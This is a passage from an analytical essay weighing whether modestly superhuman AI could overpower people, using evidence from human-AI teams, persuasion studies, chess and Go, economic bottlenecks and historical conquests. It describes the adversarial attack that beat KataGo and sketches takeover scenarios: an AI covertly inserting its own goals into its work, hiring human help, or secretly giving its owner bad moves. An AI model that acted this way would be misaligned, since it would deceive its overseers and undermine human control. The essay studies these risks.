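In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) turn this idea into a theorem about any rule that combines two partners' answers based on each partner's confidence. They argue that such a rule can beat the better partner only if the correlation between the partners' errors is below a threshold. Above it, the partners mostly disagree on questions where both are close to guessing, so their confidence is little help in choosing between their answers. In 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, teams below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better partner. Teams above it gained 0.3 points, which could be chance.

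The paper's exact threshold is less reliable than its general idea. The formula is exact only for equally good partners whose accuracy is close to chance, where the threshold is about 0.5. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, it gives 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

A standard calculation also suggests a softer limit, because pairing helps less when the partners' errors are correlated. If each partner receives a signal about the right answer with bell-curve noise, and the two are equally good, combining their signals optimally strengthens the evidence by a factor of √(2/(1 + *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between their noise. Two partners who are each right 75% of the time would together be right 83% of the time if *r* is 0, 79% if it is 0.4 and 76% if it is 0.8. The gain disappears only when *r* reaches 1, but a gain of one point is easy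 to lose through ordinary mistakes in using the AI. If one partner is weaker, that partner adds nothing when *r* equals the ratio of the weaker signal's strength to the stronger's, which is well below 1 if the gap is large.

A proof in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also shows that someone who used an AI's advice ideally would never do worse for having it. The losses in the experiments therefore come from how people use AI, though some may be impossible to avoid. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning two partners' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will in some situations do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it almost always defers to the same one. So people can't expect a single rule for working with AI to be safe everywhere. The theorem does leave room for one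 partner to catch the other's obvious errors, which is roughly a human supervisor's job, but a better AI makes fewer errors that are obvious to a person.

Overlap is likely to grow as AI learns more of what people know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that much of the gain came from a simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and there are fewer such things as models improve.

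Recchia and colleagues also ran experiments with questions outside most participants' knowledge and a model that was usually right. In one, people had time to research the model's answers online, and afterwards they were more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

### Persuasion

The meta-analyses mostly cover tasks with a right answer or a quality score, whereas persuasion is closer to a contest for power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

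The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversations. Ordinary people recruited online raised it by 4.7 points, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such people by 7.2, and 19 professional canvassers by 6.9. The strongest first-time group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and received bonuses for doing well. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI systems.

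Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight more hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters included more facts but were not significantly more persuasive, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead. No individual persuader's estimated effect was as large as the AI's.

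Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed worked much better, and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words a message and took around 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, against 12 for the restricted one. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

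In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children competed with an AI to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

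These results fit modestly superhuman AI much better than a species-like gap. The AI beat the best people available by a few points on a 100-point scale, most of its effect faded within months, and the evidence suggests its advantage came from speed, which people with AI also have. A debater who could send the AI's drafts would presumably have persuaded about as well as the AI, but the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human conversations. The study therefore can't show whether a person adds anything to the AI's persuasion, or whether a campaign should spend its whole budget on AI.

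### What these designs leave out

None of the participants in the persuasion study heard from the other side. In an election, a rival campaign with its own AI would answer those 37 claims, and voters would hear both. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that in such contests power may shift to the companies that build the AI, because they can decide which positions it argues for. The meta-analyses mostly concern tasks without an opponent, such as classifying images. In a contest, a hostile AI might seek out the cases where people wrongly overrule their own AI. Leaving out the opponent may therefore make people with AI look weaker or stronger than they would be in a real contest.

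The experiments are also short. Margondai and colleagues cite an older comparison in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a research task, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so the human advantage on long tasks has probably shrunk. But human-AI teams might do best on long tasks, because they have time to divide the work and correct a bad plan. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't show how working with AI affects skills or organisations over longer periods.

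A typical participant in these experiments works alone with one AI system, whereas companies, hospitals and armies divide work among specialists, keep records and have people review one another's decisions. The better results from dividing tasks suggest that institutions could do better than the average experiment, though only if they know which parts the AI does well. Institutions also care about more than average accuracy. A hospital may reasonably accept a few more small errors if its doctors catch the rare mistake that would kill someone, even though this lowers its overall accuracy. The 2024 analysis also excluded tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where teams may be most valuable.

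Using several AI systems to check one another could change the results most. Suppose two systems each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will on average disagree on 18 and both be wrong on only one. A person could concentrate on the 18. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the systems will disagree on only 9 questions and both be wrong on 5.5, and comparing their answers won't reveal those shared mistakes. The benefit depends on how different the systems are, and systems trained on much the same text may not differ enough.

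One experiment by Recchia and colleagues came close to this arrangement. Participants who read arguments for both possible answers before talking with the model did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. The same model wrote both arguments, so the experiment does not show how much a second, independent system would have helped.

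## Evidence from chess and Go

Board games have an opponent, unlike most experiments that pair people with AI. Chess players have faced superhuman programs for almost thirty years, first alone and then with programs of their own.

### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player's expected score against an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings. A player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0.

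| Rating deficit | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 36 |
| 200 | 24 |
| 400 | 9.1 |
| 700 | 1.7 |

A player 700 points behind might therefore get three or four draws from 100 games and no wins.

Vinding uses these ratings to argue that chess leaves little room for improvement beyond the best human play. A beginner starts at about 300, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, a span of nearly 2,600 points. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated about 3,600, some 700 points above Carlsen. Programs also took more than four decades to cross the human range, from beating novices in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997, while computing power grew about a millionfold.

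The ceiling of 3,600 is uncertain. Some rating lists already put the strongest engines (programs that choose chess moves) slightly above it. But engine ratings come from games between machines, as Nastasio (2018) points out in *Talking modern correspondence chess*. Engines so rarely play serious games against people that nobody knows exactly how many points separate Carlsen from the best of them. Vinding's comparison still holds, because the ceiling would have to be above about 5,460 for the span from champion to perfect play to be wider than the span from beginner to champion.

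The best human player can still lose almost every game even if the range above him is narrow. An expert rated 2,180 is also about 700 points below Carlsen and would lose to him almost every time. Vinding's figures are evidence against a machine being as far above the best player as the best player is above a beginner, but they are compatible with a machine that wins nearly every game.

### From Kasparov to human-computer teams

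The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lost to the program Mac Hack VI in 1967, but the chess master David Levy still beat Chess 4.7 by 4½–1½ in 1978, as El Periódico's *Magnus Carlsen reúne tres de las cuatro coronas mundiales de ajedrez* (2026) recounts. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch a year later. He still drew a four-game match with X3D Fritz in 2003, and Nastasio says that humans could no longer really compete after about 2005. So from 1997 to about 2005, the best chess programs were only modestly superhuman.

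Teams of people and engines, which players call centaurs, then stayed ahead of engines alone for some years. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, two amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Skill at running an engine evidently mattered more than skill at chess. According to a reader's comment under Nastasio's article, one of the best centaur players, Anson Williams, was rated only about 1,600 in ordinary chess.

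Nastasio interviewed Wolff Morrow, then ninth in the United States at correspondence chess, who was still using a computer from 2008. Morrow said that copying the engine's moves could earn a fairly decent rating but wouldn't take anyone to the top. He had the engine analyze moves that neither he nor it had considered, compared the resulting positions, and sometimes rejected the move with the highest evaluation. But he noticed that draws were becoming more common, and he expected that players would soon be able to prepare a set of openings that never lost, which would end the cyborg period in chess.

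### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players can think about a move for days, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use any engine. The CCLA, the American correspondence league, lists the share of draws in the first 32 world championship finals. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) gives the result of the 33rd.

| Final | Years | Games that ended in a draw |
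|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 69% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

Winning has become even harder than it looks from the last two figures. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to the Chess.com post *32nd iccf wc statistics*. Only four of the 120 games he didn't play had a winner, and The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts just one of those as an ordinary win. In the 33rd final, all ten wins came about because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title after drawing all their other games. By the federation's 2026 congress, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them draws, according to Tani (2026) in the next *Report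 of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

Edwards, who won the 32nd final, says in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame, because the defender could block the dark squares. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. He says that neural-network engines have since made such discoveries very rare. In 2018, Morrow had doubted that engines of this kind could catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases.

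Edwards won two games in the final. One came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other, according to The Spectator, was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. He put most of his effort into a third game, against Sergey Osipov, where he needed to force a black pawn forward square by square. One such advance took 37 moves of manoeuvring. The next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and after 50 the opponent can claim a draw. He tried another plan, but the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. He thinks long manoeuvres like these may be the main hope left for human players.

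The person may now add little to a chess engine. One commenter on *Cyborg Periods* guesses that a player could replace the human contribution by buying more hardware. The 33rd final suggests that more hardware may also add little. According to Uski (2023), in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, one finalist, Tansel Turgut, had a machine that could run 256 threads at once. He finished level with nine others. But a player can always accept the engine's move, so a person who adds almost nothing to a good engine can still be very hard to beat.

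Both things are true because once the best human players have engines, chess has little headroom, meaning room for anyone to play better than they do. Suppose a stronger player never loses, wins a share *w* of the games and draws the rest. Its average score is (1 + *w*)/2, which is a lead of 400 × log₁₀((1 + *w*)/(1 − *w*)) points under the Elo formula. If *w* is 10%, the lead is only 35 points. A person whose engine can draw nine games out of ten against a perfect player is therefore at most 35 points below that player.

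Nobody knows the value of *w* against a perfect player. Games between equals reveal only the mistakes that an equal can punish, so a perfect player might win more often than the finals suggest. The draws also depend on a balanced start. Organisers of engine tournaments get more wins by starting games from risky, lopsided positions, and the ICCF has tried the same. In the thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), a player in that trial expected 99% of the games to have a winner. Good engines therefore protect people mainly when they start from a position they can hold.

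### Older engines against newer ones

A match between engines of different strength is a better test than correspondence finals of what happens to people whose AI trails the strongest. Probably every finalist checks moves with a recent version of the same engine, Stockfish. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a match between its program AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, which had come out in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 57%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points. Stockfish still avoided defeat in about five games out of six. The two programs ran on very different hardware, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of age.

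Larger rating gaps are much worse for the weaker side. In Kovaci's *WCCE 2026*, a report on a hobbyist tournament, the engine Alexandria beat Laser 12–0 and Pawnocchio beat Xiphos 12–0. Laser and Xiphos seem to date from before most engines adopted neural networks. The two 12–0 scores were the most lopsided of the round, and the choice of openings may have exaggerated them. But an engine would need a rating lead of about 490 points to have a 50% chance of winning twelve games in a row.

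Human effort doesn't make up for a large gap between chess engines. A post in the thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* describes old online discussions in which players spent dozens of hours working with an engine such as Fritz 10, from 2006, to prove that a position was winning. Stockfish 15, from 2022, quickly refutes their whole analysis. In chess, a person can expect to draw most games if their engine is slightly behind, but to lose if it is sixteen years behind. Six months of lag in general AI could resemble either case, since AI systems are improving at a different speed and on tasks with different room for improvement.

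### Go

The weaker side has less chance of avoiding defeat in Go than in chess, because the second player usually receives compensation that includes half a point, which rules out a draw. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, no professional could expect to match the best programs.

Professional Go players did get better, however. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and those moves were better than the new moves of earlier years. Humans learned from their stronger opponent, which chimpanzees have hardly been able to do, though they did not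 catch up with the programs.

In 2023 a weaker player did beat a superhuman program, in a different way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. After more than a million practice games, it won over 97% of the time against KataGo at superhuman settings. It made a small living group inside KataGo's territory, which led KataGo to surround the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounded the ring and captured all of it, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

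Elo ratings can't describe this result because they give each player a single number. The attacking program beats the champion, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacking program because they see the trap and play better Go. Elo ratings would therefore favor the amateurs over the champion, but the champion is far stronger than they are. A system can be much stronger than people on average and still have a weakness that a much weaker opponent can reliably exploit.

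KataGo's weakness also proved hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on positions that people had built to show the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

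The attacks on KataGo are encouraging for people who face stronger AI, because they show that weaker tools can find holes in a stronger system. The same method would be just as useful to a hostile AI looking for holes in the AI that people rely on. The attackers also needed a copy of KataGo that stayed the same while they lost game after game to it. People could practise like that against a model they own, but they would have far fewer chances against an AI that had escaped or kept changing.

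### Why conflict may not resemble a board game

Board games remove most of the advantages of speed. Players take turns, and a correspondence finalist has an average of five days per move, so an engine that thinks a thousand times faster than its owner still makes only one move per turn. In a real conflict, an AI might act many times before people had decided on their first reply.

Both sides in chess also know every rule and see every piece, whereas the more able side in a war or a market often wins by doing something the other side didn't know was possible. Vinding himself calls chess a limited game that does not reflect all relevant abilities. There may be much more room for improvement in weapons design or political strategy, and those fields have no rule that gives the weaker side a draw for holding out long enough.

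The correspondence chess record also depends on engines that search for the best move for whoever runs them, so players don't have to wonder whether an engine is working against them. If an engine occasionally gave its owner a losing move on purpose, the owner would need the skill to notice, and by 2022 hardly any player had it.

Chess players start with equal armies, but humans facing the first modestly superhuman AI would start with nearly all the factories, money and soldiers. Extra material helps a great deal even against perfect play. A strong club player who starts a slow game with an extra queen should beat any engine, even one rated more than a thousand points higher.

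## Capital, institutions and know-how: evidence from the economy

The value of people's head start depends on whether an AI could do without what they already have. Besides factories, money and soldiers, people have laws, the trust that lets strangers trade, and skills that firms have built up over decades. Grace and others argue that human power lies mostly in these resources. If so, a modestly superhuman AI would need people to let it use these resources.

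### Intelligence and power

Grace compares a Stone Age genius with an average modern person and attributes the modern person's advantages to society. She also argues that someone twice as clever as everybody else doesn't get technology that is twice as good, though they may earn more and buy a larger share of the same technology. She concludes that an AI in that position would have no more reason than a household does today to build up a private stock of inventions, and would do better to sell its work.

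An AI might never receive the proceeds of its work. A person's power depends heavily on whether others employ them, listen to them, pay them or elect them, and people may not extend those privileges to AI. Grace adds that AI systems presumably don't need wages, so the money would go to their owners. An AI could then do a large share of the world's work and accumulate nothing. She allows that an AI might still gain some influence through its work. One that writes advertisements, for example, could slip in something that serves its own goals while still meeting the brief.

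Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, separate intelligence from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they credit its growth in humans to knowledge and tools rather than biology. They regard AI as another such tool and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They accept that chess is an exception, because machines calculate so fast, but they think few important tasks resemble it.

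Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments of 2026 come close to testing the second prediction and seem to count against it, since the AI raised far more in donations than professional canvassers did. The result doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests in which people give up a small bonus, on the grounds that people often give to charity anyway. But they also expected speed to be irrelevant in most fields, and the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its speed and message length.

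In a footnote, Grace mentions another exception, which is that a whole society does no better than its best member at some tasks. If no person can solve a kind of mathematical problem, humanity can't either, and the first AI to solve it surpasses everyone at once, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are close to this case. Making a weapon or governing a country is different because it takes many people with different skills.

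### Knowledge that nobody has published

*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, argues that knowledge limits most minds more than computing power does. A chip that runs one program can run another, but knowing French literature well won't help anyone design a rocket. Rocket companies know most about rockets, and armies and their suppliers know most about making weapons, so Lee expects the best AI in each field to come from organisations already working there or their partners. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people.

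Lee also thinks that inventors learn mostly by trying things. Thomas Edison, for example, tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a superintelligent AI secretly building swarms of tiny robots. When Lee asked him about the need for trial and error, Bostrom replied that a cleverer designer could look for a design that would work despite gaps in its knowledge, much as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them. That may be true of a mind far beyond ours, but an AI slightly better than the best engineers would presumably need only somewhat fewer trials than they do.

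In his essay, Lee suspected that AI would level off near human ability on many tasks once it reached the frontier of human knowledge. In mathematics, it has since gone past that frontier, but checking a proof doesn't require physical experiments, as developing a filament does.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe how slow or dangerous trials hold back AI. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, with better cars collecting better data, but this took over two decades because developers could expand testing on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. A program from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use doctors' antibiotic prescriptions as one of its signals, so it was partly relying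 on doctors to have spotted the sepsis first.

Some evidence from programmers suggests that AI does not supply all the know-how its users lack. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet the whole productivity gain, 3.6% by the end of 2024, came from the experienced programmers. If AI had supplied everything that matters in programming, beginners should have gained the most. The finding concerns models that are about two years old, and newer ones may need less expert supervision.

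Also, know-how protects people only while it stays in their heads. Grace expects AI to be able to pick up unwritten knowledge as people do, by copying habits, learning from colleagues and using things others have made, if people give it the same opportunities. A firm gives AI agents those opportunities when it lets them handle its messages, repairs and purchases. Each firm does this for its own benefit, and its knowledge becomes a little less scattered every time.

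Lee's last argument is that building anything takes human help, and that people won't help unless they understand what they are doing and why. But most of the hundred thousand or so people who worked on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were making a bomb, and they came to work because someone paid them. An AI with money could hire people through companies in the same way, but it would lack the government backing that let the project requisition land, enforce secrecy and spend for years without showing a result.

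### How slow steps limit fast ones

An AI with all the necessary knowledge would still have to wait for any step it couldn't speed up. The formula for a job that only partly speeds up also applies to companies and economies. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster, or 1/(0.2 + 0.08). However fast AI does that 80%, the whole job can't go more than 5 times faster.

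| Share of work that AI speeds up | Whole job, at 10 times the speed | Whole job, at 100 times the speed | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The last column shows why people can agree about bottlenecks and still disagree about the future. When AI does 80% of the work, making it faster hardly matters. Raising its share from 95% to 99% increases the highest possible gain fivefold. Anyone who expects bottlenecks to keep change slow is making a prediction about the last few tasks, which are the hardest to predict.

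Software is the best place to look for such bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

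| What developers produce | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of work because AI may write longer programs. But the gains shrink at every stage, and in the stages near the end people review the code and decide what to launch. Under the speed-up formula, AI would produce a gain of 1.3 by eliminating about 23% of the work of releasing software and leaving the rest unchanged.

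Demirer and colleagues express the bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. Suppose the two start with equal weight, human effort stays the same, and AI's contribution grows by a factor of *x*. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of (½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3). Doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%.

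Buyers are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number had risen since mid-2025 in most of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and MIT Sloan likewise reports no matching increase in downloads or reviews. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them; the data don't show which. A company with no human staff would face this limit too, since people would still have to choose its products.

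The study isn't a randomised experiment, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more. Even so, the gain in releases rose from 10% with autocomplete alone to 30% with all three kinds of tool. The bottleneck is easing, but far more slowly than the tools are improving.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the wider economy to adjust over decades. Electric power brought little measurable productivity gain for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, because factories benefited only once their owners had redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. They cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that nearly a year after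 ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

These figures are old for a field that changes this fast. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also questions the inference from them, because effects that arrive gradually at first may not keep resembling those of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they leave military AI out of their analysis and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. These are large exceptions when the question is who would hold power.

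Slow adoption also has a drawback for people who might one day need to defend themselves. A hospital or water company that takes ten years to change its working methods keeps its staff and habits, which makes it hard for AI to displace them. But it also faces any hostile AI with tools years behind those available to it, a far longer lag than the few months between the best open and closed models.

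### If institutions stop needing people

All these barriers exist because companies, governments and armies can't yet manage without people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence is also the main reason institutions serve people as well as they do. We influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly make what workers want to buy. Governments that need skilled taxpayers have reason to educate their citizens, and even a dictator needs police who will obey orders.

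If AI does this work more cheaply, people lose that influence, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues expect each firm and government to hand over a little more to AI because its rivals are doing so, and firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. They don't assume any plot or sudden jump in AI's ability. The result could be a gap in power like the one between humans and chimpanzees, without AI having to win a contest against people.

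Grace points out that the usual argument for catastrophe from AI seems to apply to corporations too, since they pursue goals that differ from ours and can do things no individual can. Yet they haven't destroyed us. One of several possible reasons she suggests is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent. A corporation run entirely by AI would lack that restraint.

The nearest existing example is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs its citizens less, so it can leave them untaxed, which gives them less reason to take part in politics. It can also buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues think a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would behave similarly. But oil revenue doesn't always weaken established institutions. Norway was a democracy when it struck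 oil in 1969 and has remained one, although it never stopped taxing its citizens. Pensioners are another possible counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in many rich countries court them because they vote and own property. They may be safe only because the officials and soldiers who uphold their rights are also human and expect to grow old.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues most directly about whether people will stay in charge of the work that AI does. A post responding to Narayanan, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, notes that people turned to brain power when machines replaced muscle, and asks what brain power will be for once machines replace that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. They have in mind audits, monitoring, limited access to important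 systems, and switches that stop a process when something goes wrong. They don't propose that a person approve every action, because they think this would either become a formality or lose out to less careful competitors.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can supervise work at that scale and speed, and they expect firms that insist on strict supervision to lose to firms that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect answer this with the example of self-driving cars, where the most careful developer, Waymo, pulled ahead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving division and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. But this example covers only a handful of companies, in an industry where failures are visible and regulators can revoke permission to operate. A firm that delegates its purchasing and hiring to AI harms nobody on any particular day, so neither customers nor regulators have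 an obvious reason to punish it.

Kulveit and colleagues may be wrong about the pace. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and similar ones for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Wars, shortages or political resistance might stop progress while people are still necessary. People would still be necessary at 80% automation in the table above, but a society that stopped there would already have given up much of its bargaining power to whoever owned the AI.

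### Which assets would still protect people

Wages are the protection most people have now, and that protection may fail with little warning. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do everything. The table of bottlenecks suggests why. While a few tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output, so the work becomes more valuable. Once AI can do them too, human work is no longer a bottleneck. People could therefore be earning more than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

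Owning capital is a more lasting advantage, because someone who holds shares in AI companies or the land under their data centres gets an income without working. Many people own neither. Governments could make up for this by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them to fund it. Broad ownership seems safer than payments that a government can cut, though shares protect their owners only as far as courts are willing to enforce their claims.

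Physical control over power stations, chip factories and data centres would protect people well against an AI that acted openly against them, but much less against gradual replacement. To use that control, people would have to switch off systems that by then ran their payments, hospitals and food deliveries, and on any given day waiting would seem less disruptive.

All these claims on property and services ultimately depend on the people who enforce the law. Kulveit and colleagues stress that police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that a government can't treat the population it recruits them from too badly. States have strong reasons to replace them with AI, because AI officials and soldiers would be cheap and obedient, and because other states may be building AI forces to use against them. Even so, the state's dependence on human enforcers may be the most valuable dependence to keep.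 A country can't preserve wages by decree if machines do the work better, but it can keep its police and army human, accept some loss of efficiency, and let the rest of the economy automate freely.

Governments could also track how much influence people still have. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from that of labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Labour's share has been stable for so long that a lasting fall would be hard to miss. But because wages might rise first, AI's share of decisions could be the earlier signal, though no statistical office has a century of data on it.

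## Conquests between human societies

People control nearly all the world's factories, money and soldiers, which would be a great advantage against a hostile AI, but the richer side has lost conflicts before. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztec emperor ruled several million people from one of the largest cities on Earth. Little more than two years later, Cortés had taken the city, which was by then largely in ruins.

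In some ways, conquests like this are a better guide to AI than chimpanzees are. Both sides had language, laws, armies and knowledge built up over many generations, so neither had a kind of ability that the other lacked. The invaders' lead was limited, as a modestly superhuman AI's would be, and the defenders could bargain, learn and choose allies. But unlike the invaders, who came as strangers, AI learns from people's records and runs on their machines.

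### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) bases its argument on three conquests of the early sixteenth century, two Spanish and one Portuguese.

Cortés landed with 508 soldiers, 100 sailors and sixteen horses, according to Daniel's *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs*. The Totonacs on the coast joined him. Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory, fought him before joining him. In November 1519 he reached the capital, Tenochtitlan, where he soon seized the emperor Moctezuma and ruled through him for several months. In May 1520 he went back to the coast, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fled on the night of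 30 June and lost perhaps 800 to 1,200 men, more than Cortés had landed with. Smallpox spread through the region that year. Cortés rebuilt his army in Tlaxcala with newly arrived Spaniards, launched 13 small warships on the lake around the capital and took the city in August 1521, after a siege of about 90 days.

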